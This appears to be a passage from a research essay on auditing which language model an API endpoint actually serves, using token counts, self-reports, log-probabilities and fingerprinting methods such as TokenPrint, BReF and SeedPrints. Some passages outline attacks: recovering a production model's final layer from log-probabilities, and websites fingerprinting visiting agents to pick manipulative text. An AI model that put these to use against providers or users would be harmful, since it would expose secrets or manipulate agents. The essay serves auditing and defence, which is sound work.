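| Weights | Exact equality with a reference copy, statistics of the learned numbers | Developer and host, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Hardware | Attested software and weights | Data-centre operator, and customers if the provider offers attestation |

#### The name on the reply

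The model name in a reply is easy to read but is weak evidence of which model replied, because the provider writes it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes another field, system_fingerprint, which helps customers notice changes in the systems that run a model. Despite its name, this field is also a label from the provider, and nobody can derive it from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The service returns the model name but always leaves system_fingerprint empty.

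Token counts are more informative. Each model family splits text into tokens differently, so the same message can have different token counts on different models, and the customer sees the count on the bill. Parikh found an endpoint on OpenRouter that was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. It billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages. Those are exactly Gemma 4's counts, while Llama 4 Maverick normally uses 15, 40 and 21.

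A dishonest host could presumably correct its bills once it knew people were checking them. Hidden instructions also raise the token count. Parikh paid for 1,247 input tokens when asking Grok 4.7 for today's date, a question that uses only 12 tokens with GPT-4o. The token count is therefore most useful when several hosts offer the same model and only one host's count differs.

#### Asking the model what it is

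It is tempting just to ask. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each and sorted the 250 answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Exact model | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Right vendor or family only | 43.6% |
| Wrong model from the right vendor | 10.4% |
| A different vendor | 25.2% |

Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3 named themselves exactly, and both did so every time. In all ten trials, DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5, so a model can identify itself consistently and still be wrong.

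In terms of error rates, a customer who accepted only the exact name would have had a false nonmatch rate of 92%. Rejecting only those models that named another vendor would still have given a rate of about 25%. (Yan and colleagues took the name in each request as the truth, so if a host had secretly substituted another model, a correct answer would have counted as wrong.)

Other studies report very different figures because their questions differed. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. The cases it collected include Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four models that reason before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact name.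 Such answers could expose a crude swap between vendors, but not the substitution of a cheap model for an expensive one from the same family.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to confuse 16 models by hiding questions about identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and by following up evasive answers with more direct questions. The share of conversations in which a model stated a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. These figures measure how easily a model gives way under pressure, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would get a wrong answer. Rates also differed widely within model families. Kimi K2.5 stated a false identity in 61% of conversations and its successor, K2.6, in 11%, while the rate fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that developers trained the later versions more carefully to identify themselves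 correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that a model may claim to be another because its training text is full of references to other models, and it can identify itself correctly only if training supplies its identity. They found clear differences between the outputs of models that made such claims and those of the models they claimed to be, and concluded that the claims were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, since a model that learns from another's answers might also pick up its name. But they did not test known pairs of teacher and student, so they can't show that this happened. Different outputs don't entirely rule out distillation either, because a student can learn from several teachers and then change during further training. On present evidence, a model's false claim about its identity is therefore a poor basis for alleging that it was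 copied from another.

A correct name doesn't prove that a provider is serving the advertised model either, because the system prompt can tell any model what to call itself. Self-reports can still support other evidence. When asked directly, the suspicious Maverick endpoint gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three answers, while two other hosts' copies of Maverick named Llama and Meta every time. The token counts and one-word answers also pointed to Gemma, so Parikh concluded that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4. Parikh left unresolved the case of another endpoint that failed the test, which was sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its replies named DeepSeek, but its visible reasoning included a question about whether it was allowed to call itself Gemma.

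#### Text

Text is the most widely available signal that carries much information. Parikh checked 96 endpoints with 96 questions, each asked four times, for a total of $7.20. Results like this make text the obvious starting point for anyone without special access.

Customers don't fully control the measurement, though. Testers often set a model's temperature, which governs how random its answers are, to zero so that the same question usually gets the same answer. Anthropic no longer allows this on Claude 4.7 and later models, where any temperature below 1 produces an error. A tester must then ask each question repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears, as Parikh did. Providers may also add hidden text before the question, which makes it harder to give two endpoints exactly the same prompt.

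Anthropic also mentions a text watermark in Claude's output, which may be missing if a request changes the temperature. Such a watermark could help someone recognise Claude's text. But if detecting it requires a secret key, as in the scheme that Gloaguen and colleagues adapted, customers can't detect it without Anthropic's help.

#### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities give more information per request than text alone, because they show how likely the alternatives to each chosen token were. OpenAI returns them for at most 20 likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary that typically contains tens of thousands or more. Not all its models support the option, and OpenAI warns that support varies particularly among newer reasoning models.

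*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that no reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. OpenAI doesn't let customers switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the restriction still holds, neither model provides log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility service ignores requests for them and returns an empty field.

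Log-probabilities are least available for some of the models that customers pay the most for. A tester with a trusted copy of an open-weight model can read every log-probability from that copy, but can compare them with the endpoint's only if the endpoint returns some too.

#### Activations, weights and hardware

Anyone who can open both weight files can check whether they are identical by comparing them number for number. Even with that access, it is harder to tell whether one model was derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* measured how far the weights of various models lay from those of Llama 2, using the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged over the layers. The distance ranged from 0.7 to 189 for 11 models derived from Llama 2, and from 115 to 145 for three that were not. A heavily retrained derivative can therefore be further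 from its parent than a model with a different origin, at least by this simple measure. The distances between activations also overlapped across the two groups.

An auditor who receives a weights file from the provider still needs evidence that the endpoint is running that model. Attestation could provide this evidence, but the provider has to install suitable hardware and pass on the signed statement.

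### Who has to agree

In biometrics, acceptability is how willing people are to let a system measure them. With models, the provider decides what others may measure, and the provider may be the suspect. When we apply the criterion to models, we therefore also need to ask who must find the measurement acceptable. The developer may be a different company from the provider, and both may want secrecy. Measurement could also expose the messages of the provider's other customers, which pass through the same machines.

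Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so sending them to an outside checker is risky. Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a closed model, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only a short list of tokens, but it also let users make chosen tokens more likely. An attacker could push one token after another into the list and so work out the probability of every token. With enough of these full sets of probabilities, the attacker could recover the size of the model's final layer and, up to a change of coordinates, the numbers in it. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models.

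OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The same geometry could be used to check a model's identity, so restrictions that protect the developer's secrets can also remove a signal that an honest checker could use.

Providers may also have a security reason to make their models harder to identify. Yan and colleagues designed their multiple-choice questions to let a website identify the model behind a visiting agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for someone. The website presents the questions as a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that normally separates people from software. With 30 answers, the method identified the right model 99.7% of the time across 28 combinations of agent and model. Yan and colleagues treat the website as the attacker, because a site that knows the model can choose the manipulative text most likely to work on it. The agent's owner has not agreed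 to the test and probably won't notice it. A provider that tried to blur its models' habits could truthfully say it was protecting its users, even though it would also make audits harder.

Privacy matters most at the deeper levels of access. Asking a service about poets exposes nobody else's data, but an auditor who reads server logs or records activations from live traffic may see what patients told a medical chatbot. Privacy measures can also remove signals that outsiders could otherwise use. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to streamed replies so that an eavesdropper learns less from the size of each piece. Those sizes might also have helped to identify the model, though the customer can switch the padding off.

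An auditor can limit the privacy risk by sending only invented prompts and recording activations only for those prompts. Keeping the weights secret during an inspection is harder, but the provider could let an independent examiner compare them on the provider's own machines and publish only whether they match.

Terms of service are a further obstacle, because a provider can forbid reverse-engineering or automated testing and close the account of anyone who tries it. It is debatable whether asking for the name of a bird counts as reverse-engineering, and a provider might not notice such a question. When Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to look for fingerprinting questions, it detected the jumbled secret prompts from the 2024 method but none of the ordinary questions in French. Auditors can therefore collect signals with natural-looking questions even where the provider would rather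 forbid them, but an auditor who needs evidence for a court may not want to break a contract to get it.

Honest companies also withhold weights and log-probabilities, so a refusal to provide them is weak evidence of fraud. A reseller's refusal to return log-probabilities is almost no evidence if the model's own developer doesn't offer them either.

A buyer or regulator doesn't have to accept a provider's refusal, just as airports don't let travellers who refuse security screening board the plane. A hospital could make attestation a condition of its contract, or insist on a right to test the endpoint at any time, and take its business elsewhere if the provider refuses. Under the EU's AI Act, when the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can request access through the API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

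Negotiating a right to inspect takes bargaining power, which a government department or a large marketplace might have but someone spending $20 a month does not. After Parikh reported the suspicious Maverick endpoint, its provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter, which had its own records of the traffic, reproduced the counts the next day. Five days later, the endpoint was no longer in OpenRouter's catalogue. Parikh does not report who removed it, but a marketplace that can check its sellers and drop them is in a much stronger position than any one of its customers.

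Conditions also work only on a provider who wants something in return, such as a contract, a listing or permission to operate. A host that secretly runs a restricted model won't apply for permission. To find it, the regulator has to buy access as an ordinary customer, and can then collect only text, token counts and, at some hosts, a few log-probabilities.

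## Uniqueness: telling a model apart from its relatives

Jain and colleagues say that any two people should differ sufficiently in a biometric trait. By analogy, any two models that count as different under a claim must differ enough in the signal for a test to tell them apart.

Which models a signal must tell apart depends on the claim being verified. A quantised copy counts as different if a contract promises full precision, but not if a developer is looking for unlicensed descendants. Identical copies don't differ in any signal, so the criterion only applies to models whose weights differ.

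### Why close relatives are the hard comparison

An impostor at a fingerprint scanner is usually unrelated to the person they claim to be. Few people have an identical twin, but most commercial models have several close relatives. A provider looking for a cheaper substitute has good reason to pick a relative, since it presumably sounds more like the original and fewer customers would complain. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing services from their text, lists the likely substitutes as an older release, a smaller sibling or a model from another family. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also lists quantised copies, and notes that providers are under pressure to reduce response times as well as costs.

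The audit of unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* fits this expectation. Of the 11 endpoints that failed its fingerprint test, seven most closely matched another model from the same developer, and four matched a model from a different developer. For example, two of the three resellers seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

Some of the seven don't look like fraud, though. An endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o. A seller gains nothing by secretly providing a more expensive model, so the test may have confused two related models.

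A coarse enough signal can't separate even unrelated models. For example, the endpoint labeled GPT-4o mini behaved like Qwen2.5 7B, and the real versions of these two models have close scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at 44.6% for GPT-4o mini and 42.9% for Qwen. Their scores on a mathematics competition are further apart, at 14.4% and 3.3%. Benchmark scores do well on universality and measurability because every chat model has one and anyone can measure it, but many models can share the same score.

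Better signals easily separate unrelated models, and most of the remaining errors are between models from the same developer. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 current models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 "by first instinct", and trained a classifier to name the model from the list. From one list, the classifier named the right model 92.7% of the time. Of its 55 errors, 37 confused two models from the same developer. The 51 models came from 17 developers, so random errors would mostly have been between models from different developers. With four lists per decision, accuracy rose to 97.1%, and every remaining error was between models from the same developer.

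Models from the same family are also harder to tell apart by their ordinary prose. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave models 799 open-ended prompts and tried to identify which model wrote each reply. With eight candidates from eight families, their classifier was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% by guessing. With only two candidates, both Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

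Among the Llama pairs, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were the hardest to tell apart, while Llama 3.1 70B and the newer Llama 4 Maverick were the easiest. This is a problem for customers, because the obvious substitute for a provider trying to save money is the smaller model from the same generation.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts it had not been trained on, it identified the source of 95% of replies that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of replies that rewrote a given text. A rewriting task determines most of the content, so the model's own habits have little effect on the reply.

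### Where natural fingerprints come from

Models from different developers differ in almost everything, including their training data, so naturally their writing differs too. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) removed these differences one at a time to see which leave a recognisable trace.

Researchers had each model continue the first 50 characters of each of a million web pages. They then trained a small language model as a classifier to identify which model wrote a continuation. If the models wrote identically, the classifier could do no better than chance.

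The first test used six public models of about 7 billion parameters each. For the other tests, Suzuki and colleagues trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text and varied only the factors shown in the table.

| What differed | Models | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, data and training method | 6 | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size: 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters | 3 | 55.6% | 33.3% |
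| Learning rate | 3 | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Random seed | 3 | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Weight decay | 3 | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| Starting weights only | 3 | 39.9% | 33.3% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero. The random seed is an arbitrary number that determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Three models with the same size, data and settings were still distinguishable because their seeds differed.

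Data order seems to explain much of the effect of the seed. Changing only the order affected word frequencies more than changing only the starting weights. A much simpler classifier that only counted word pieces reached 44.5% on the models with different seeds, close to the language-model classifier's 46.1%. So most of the detectable difference between these models was in how often each used particular words.

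Weak habits can identify a model if a tester collects enough texts from it. The 46% accuracy is for a decision from a single text. Suppose that the errors fall evenly on the two wrong models and that the texts are independent. If a tester classifies 100 texts from one endpoint and takes the most frequent answer, that answer will be right about 98% of the time.

As Suzuki and colleagues followed some of their models from 10 billion to 1 trillion training tokens, the differences between the models shrank and the classifier became steadily less accurate at telling them apart. Large commercial models are trained for even longer, so two runs that differed only in their seeds might end up very similar. However, developers rarely repeat a run and change only the seed.

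Fine-tuning left the same traces on a smaller scale. Three models that started from the same weights and were trained on the same instructions in different orders could be told apart 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. So two providers who fine-tune the same open model would probably end up with slightly different fingerprints even if they used the same data.

In this respect models resemble identical twins, who also have different fingerprints. But nobody can regrow a finger with only one condition changed, as they can retrain a model, and the science of human distinctiveness is less complete than its reputation suggests. In *Some Research Problems in Biometrics*, Ross, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) called distinctiveness and persistence over time the two central tenets of biometric recognition, but wrote that knowledge of both was incomplete even for the four most studied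 traits: fingerprints, faces, irises and voices. People often inferred distinctiveness anecdotally from error rates rather than studying the biology systematically. The first research problem on their list was how to quantify uniqueness and permanence robustly.

The "high" rating that fingerprints get for distinctiveness is therefore not a measured standard for judging a signal for models. Researchers who study models can at least run the controlled experiment, but their task is harder because developers deliberately produce new models that are almost the same as old ones.

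### Measuring resemblance with TokenPrint

Classifiers can show that two models differ, but their accuracy depends on which other models are in the test. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) instead compare pairs of models on a common scale in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", along with pieces of code and questions in Chinese and other languages. For each text, they listed the 20 next tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability.

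They measured the overlap between two lists *A* and *B* as the number of tokens in both, divided by the number of different tokens in either:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

In an invented example with lists of four tokens, model A's list for "The capital of France is" is "Paris", "a", "the" and "located", and model B's is "Paris", "the", "one" and "known". The lists share two tokens and contain six different tokens altogether, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The similarity of two models is their average overlap over all 250 texts. With lists of 20, a similarity of 0.48 means that the models typically share about 13 tokens, and 0.22 means about seven.

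Wu and colleagues mostly read the lists from a layer just before the end of the network, which requires access to the weights. The final output works at least as well. A pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups about 90% of the time with the final output, and 87% with only its five most likely tokens. A tester might therefore need only a service that returns a few log-probabilities and accepts unfinished text without wrapping it in a chat format.

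The table gives the average similarity for each kind of relationship. The corrected figure allows for tokens that two models tend to share whatever the text. Wu and colleagues estimated this overlap by comparing one model's list for one text with the other model's list for a different text, then subtracted it from the uncorrected similarity.

| Relationship | Similarity | Corrected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
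| Identical training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Different sizes in one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No relationship on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The highest average similarity is between three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models that share no weights but learned from the same text in the same order. This average covers only three pairs and could be peculiar to Pythia, so Wu and colleagues looked at other models trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Cerebras-GPT comes from another organisation and divides text into different tokens, and RWKV doesn't use the usual transformer architecture. At the final output, the corrected similarity to Pythia was 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT and 0.43 for RWKV, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no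 documented relationship.

The resemblance also appears very early. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models had a corrected similarity of 0.25, when accuracy on a set of simple factual questions was only about 2%. So having learned the same right answers can't fully explain why the two models were alike.

This can be true even though Suzuki and colleagues could tell models apart despite identical data, because a classifier with a million examples can detect small differences between models that are very similar on a coarser scale. TokenPrint implies that customers may see a high score because of shared data. This is a serious problem for a developer claiming that its weights were copied, since a rival that trained its own model on the same text might appear to have copied them.

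### The gap between 0.82 and 0.81

Averages hide the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Wu and colleagues also compared models with quantised copies of themselves, and base models, which only continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to answer requests.

| Compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| One model at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 8-bit copy | 0.92 |
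| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 4-bit copy | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 4-bit copy | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its base model | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model | 0.76 |

Suppose an auditor has enrolled Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and is willing to accept a 4-bit copy of it but not the base model. The copy scores 0.82 and the base model scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.80 accepts both, and one of 0.83 rejects both. A threshold of 0.815 gets both right, but it relies on a difference of about one token in every eight lists. The averages in the earlier table had margins of error as large as 0.013, so another set of 250 texts might well reverse the order.

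The two models behave very differently in use. The base model may continue a request for help instead of answering it, and it normally hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. TokenPrint barely detects the difference, presumably because its texts mostly test factual knowledge, which instruction tuning changes little. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the order of the likely tokens about as much as instruction tuning does. A single ordinary request in chat form would probably tell the two models apart, which is a good reason to combine signals that miss different things.

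A stricter claim is easier to check. If the contract promises at least 16-bit precision, a threshold of 0.95 would accept the 0.98 in the first row and reject everything else in the table. This is encouraging, but it is based on only a few measurements.

Claims about lineage are the hardest to verify. Five models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from known bases, including the three in the earlier table, scored 0.57, 0.46, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26 against those bases, so accepting them all would require a threshold no higher than 0.26. But GPT-2 and OPT, two older models that different companies trained independently on overlapping web text, score 0.40, and Pythia pairs score as high as 0.51. Raising the threshold above 0.51 to exclude these pairs would reject four of the five true descendants. Wu and colleagues therefore offer their averages as reference ranges, not as thresholds for judging a single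 pair.

They also prove that better tuning can't fully solve this. If inheriting weights and training separately on similar data can produce the same fingerprint, no score computed from that fingerprint can distinguish the two cases.

Quite apart from any particular method, models can be as close together as a developer likes. Modarres and colleagues showed this by training an adapter and adding it at different strengths:

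*W*<sub>*α*</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *α*Δ*W*

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original weights, Δ*W* is the adapter's change to them, and *α* took eight values from 0 to 1. The stronger the adapter, the more easily a classifier could tell the model from the original. Neighbouring versions were much harder to separate. The classifier did little better than guessing at most strengths for a Llama model, and somewhat better for a Qwen model.

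With a small enough *α*, the score against the original will stay above almost any threshold that still tolerates ordinary measurement noise. People don't come in gradations like this. For models, then, we can't require every pair to be detectably different. The tester has to specify how large a difference matters and check that the signal can detect a difference of that size.

### Finding the family but missing the parent

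Wu and colleagues also used TokenPrint to search for a model's base. For each of the same five DeepSeek models, which are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model R1, they ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base ranked first for only one model, but in the top two for all five.

In two of the other four cases, the instruction-tuned version of the base ranked first. In the third, a second R1 descendant ranked first, and in the fourth, a small model from the next Qwen generation did. The one outright success was impressive because the base was a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and guessing from the model's size and tokeniser would have pointed to the general-purpose version.

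When Wu and colleagues removed the true base model from the list of candidates, a related model still ranked first every time. A regulator whose list lacks the right model could therefore get a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer. A small lead of the first candidate over the second may be a warning sign. When Wu and colleagues also removed the closest siblings, the lead shrank to less than 1% in four of the five cases.

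Models fine-tuned from the same base resemble each other because they keep most of what the base learned. The exact parent of a further-trained model differs from its own siblings only in what its last stage of training changed, and the further training may hide that difference. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a signal that relies on what relatives share. It compares models by patterns connected with refusing requests, and it assigned all 76 modified models in the test to the right one of six base families. The similarity between eight independently trained models was close to zero. A developer could use such a signal to look for descendants, but the test did not cover identifying which member of a family each model came from.

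Which relatives look alike also depends on the signal. *ReasonOps* (2026) identifies models by the kinds of steps in their written reasoning. It misidentified a Llama model trained on R1's output as a Qwen model with the same teacher 41% of the time, and made the reverse mistake 29% of the time. TokenPrint placed another Llama-based student of R1 closest to Llama. Reasoning style seems to come largely from the teacher model, while the likely next words in a factual sentence seem to depend more on the base model. An auditor could use both signals to tell such relatives apart, if the service shows its reasoning.

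There is one much better result for exact parents. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested 22 models whose direct parents are on record, and their method, BReF, ranked the right parent first for all 22. It works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D.
2. Make 13 trivial edits to the question, such as an extra space or "Please answer carefully", and record how each probability changes. This gives 52 numbers per question.
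3. For each pair of models, pick the 25 questions out of 971 to which both react most strongly.
4. Compare the directions of the changes. The score is 1 if the two models always shift in the same direction and proportions, and 0 if they shift in opposite ones.

The average score was 0.97 for a model and its parent, 0.79 for other members of the family and 0.53 for unrelated models. A single threshold for telling parents from other relatives would still misclassify some pairs, because a randomly chosen parent pair outscored a randomly chosen pair of other relatives only about 90% of the time. Parent pairs always outscored unrelated pairs. Ranking did better than a threshold because it compared scores for the same suspect, and a model that scores unusually low against its parent may score even lower against everything else.

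An auditor could verify a claim about one model more reliably by also enrolling its smaller sibling, its predecessor and its quantised copies, and accepting the endpoint only if it resembles the claimed model more than any of them. This method can't rule out relatives that the auditor doesn't have, such as a provider's private fine-tuned version.

BReF's perfect score is also somewhat fragile. When Zeng and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, the number of parents it identified correctly fell to between 18 and 20. All the errors were in the Qwen family, which had the most members in the test. With 100 selected questions instead of 25, BReF identified 19 parents correctly.

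It also needs more access than most customers have, since it uses the probabilities of all four answers for 13,594 prompts per model. Two methods that use only text found five and seven of the 22 parents. One of them, LLMmap, was designed to recognise known versions rather than trace descent, so the comparison is a little unfair.

LLMmap has trouble with new versions too. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) put LLMmap's eight questions to GLM-5.3 and the related GLM-5.3-Flash, three times each. The two models refused requests in the same style, formatted their answers alike and both called themselves "GLM by Z.ai". They were told apart by a service setting that showed whether reasoning was mandatory. This setting is evidence about configuration, and a provider could change it without changing the weights.

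The two GLM models may still differ in ways that those eight questions don't reveal. Both were among the 51 models that Meng and colleagues studied, and a model's list of numbers was usually enough to identify it. A customer who suspects a swap between related models would probably learn more by asking for a few hundred arbitrary numbers than by checking how politely the model refuses requests.

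## Permanence: updates, fine-tuning and changes in how a model is served

A list of numbers that identifies GLM-5.3 today will identify it next month only if GLM-5.3 still writes much the same list. This property is called permanence. Jain and colleagues judge it by the matching criterion, so it depends on the matcher as well as the trait. A cut changes a fingertip, but the finger still counts as unchanged if its score against the stored print stays above the threshold. The false nonmatch rate must therefore not rise much as the reference gets older.

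A person's face changes slowly, so the operator of a face recognition system has years to notice rising errors and ask for a new photograph. A model's weights stay the same until someone replaces them, but the provider can do that in seconds without telling anyone.

Sometimes the company hasn't approved the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

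### How long a signal should last

A signal can be too permanent to verify some claims about a model. Under the biometric criteria, a trait can't be too permanent, which makes sense for people because they remain the same person whatever happens to them. The biometric papers don't cover this problem because it doesn't arise in biometrics.

Suppose that a provider fine-tunes model A overnight and puts the result behind the same endpoint. A developer wants to know whether the endpoint's model descends from A, and a safety auditor wants to know whether it is still exactly the A that passed the tests. The correct decisions are:

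| What the endpoint runs | Claim: it descends from A | Claim: it is still A |
|---|---|---|
| A | accept | accept |
| A after fine-tuning | accept | reject |

Suppose a signal scores A at 98 and the fine-tuned version at 90. A threshold of 80 accepts both, which is correct for the developer but a false match for the auditor. A threshold of 95 rejects the fine-tuned version, which is correct for the auditor but a false nonmatch for the developer. No single threshold can give both the correct result in the second row, because it would have to accept and reject the same score.

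Two thresholds would solve this invented case, but they work less well when fine-tuning changes the signal less. If the fine-tuned version scored 97 instead of 90, that would suit the developer, but the auditor could hardly tell the overnight change from measurement noise. It is usually safer to use two signals, one that stays stable when the model is modified and another that is sensitive to small changes.

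Researchers already build the two kinds of signal separately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that fingerprinting methods are often designed to ignore small variations in a model, whereas a change detector should react to even the smallest change. LLMmap, which had trouble separating the two GLM models, is a fingerprinting method of this sort. Its questions are meant to produce answers that differ between models but stay the same after minor changes to one model.

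The same reasoning extends to other claims about an endpoint:

| Claim | The signal should ignore | The signal should react to |
|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | fine-tuning, quantisation, merging | a model trained from its own random weights |
| Same weights | sampling settings, system prompt, hardware | any change to the weights |
| Same behaviour | differences within the agreed tolerance | larger differences, whatever their cause |
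| Same serving configuration | chance | any change in precision, settings or hidden instructions |

### Preferences from before training

The ideal signal for tracing a model's lineage would exist before training and survive all later training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the random weights a model starts with contain anything recognisable. They fed random sequences of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model predicted next.

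An untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted one particular token after 6.35% of the longest sequences. If its predictions were spread evenly over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would get about 0.002%. With a different random seed, the same architecture most often predicted a different token, 10.2% of the time. Each model's most frequent prediction stayed the same whether the sequences had 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, whose most frequent prediction never exceeded 0.09% and changed with sequence length.

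Li and colleagues trace the bias to the architecture. Each layer includes a step that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero. This lopsidedness pushes the internal vectors for different inputs towards a common direction, which depends on the random weights. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, acts like simple averaging in an untrained model, and averaging makes the vectors still more alike. For a simplified stack of *L* attention layers reading *T* tokens, the average similarity between the tokens' vectors is roughly:

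similarity ≈ 1 − (1/*L*²)(1 − 1/*T*)

A similarity of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, the formula gives a similarity of 0.993. The model therefore ends up in nearly the same internal state whatever the input, and the tokens that fit that state get the highest probability.

Training overwrites most of this bias. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, a paper later accepted at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, measured a correlation of only about 0.006 between a model's preferences before and after training, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation levelled off there and did not fade to what unrelated models show. Nobody could see such a faint trace in a single answer, so their test combines many measurements:

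1. Generate many sequences of random vectors and feed them to both models in place of text. Neither model can have memorised them.
2. For each model, average every output over all the sequences and list the outputs with the lowest averages. Training mostly raises the scores of correct tokens, so Tong and colleagues expect the neglected ones to behave more stably.
3. Keep the outputs that appear on both lists.
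4. For each of these outputs, check whether the two models rank the random sequences in a similar order. The measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.
5. Compare the results with those from pure random numbers. If a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times, conclude that the models share a lineage.

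The probability in the last step is called a p-value. Counting only p-values below 0.01 as matches sets the false match rate at about 1% in advance, if random numbers represent unrelated models well. A similarity score such as TokenPrint's doesn't come with a known false match rate, so testers have to find a threshold by trying the score on known models.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four different seeds on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Each trained model matched only its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01, compared with 0.035 or higher for the other models' starting weights. Unlike TokenPrint, SeedPrints therefore doesn't seem to produce false family matches when models share training text.

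The trace also survived a great deal of further training. These five models all descend from Llama 2 7B:

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | about 10<sup>−41</sup> |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | about 10<sup>−96</sup> |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | about 10<sup>−100</sup> |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 |

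All five pass. Tong and colleagues warn against interpreting differences between extremely small p-values, but the last two are close enough to 0.01 to suggest that heavier retraining might make the trace undetectable. Two older methods that compare weights directly failed to recognise Code Llama. In another test, Tong and colleagues continued training one of their small models on program code. SeedPrints recognised the retrained model, but four older methods did not.

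On more ordinary changes, SeedPrints was about as good as the best existing methods. Tong and colleagues used a collection of 58 models that covers instruction tuning, other fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation, merging and distillation. A true descendant scored higher than an unrelated model about 99% of the time, and two older methods did equally well. (The distilled models presumably started from the weights of the model they were compared with. A student that started from its own random weights should keep its own trace, whoever taught it.)

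*Transformers Are Born Biased* also includes a version of this test, but it isn't independent confirmation, because largely the same team wrote both papers and the p-values are identical to those in *SeedPrints*. It describes selecting the outputs with the highest averages, whereas *SeedPrints* describes selecting those with the lowest, so one of the descriptions is presumably wrong.

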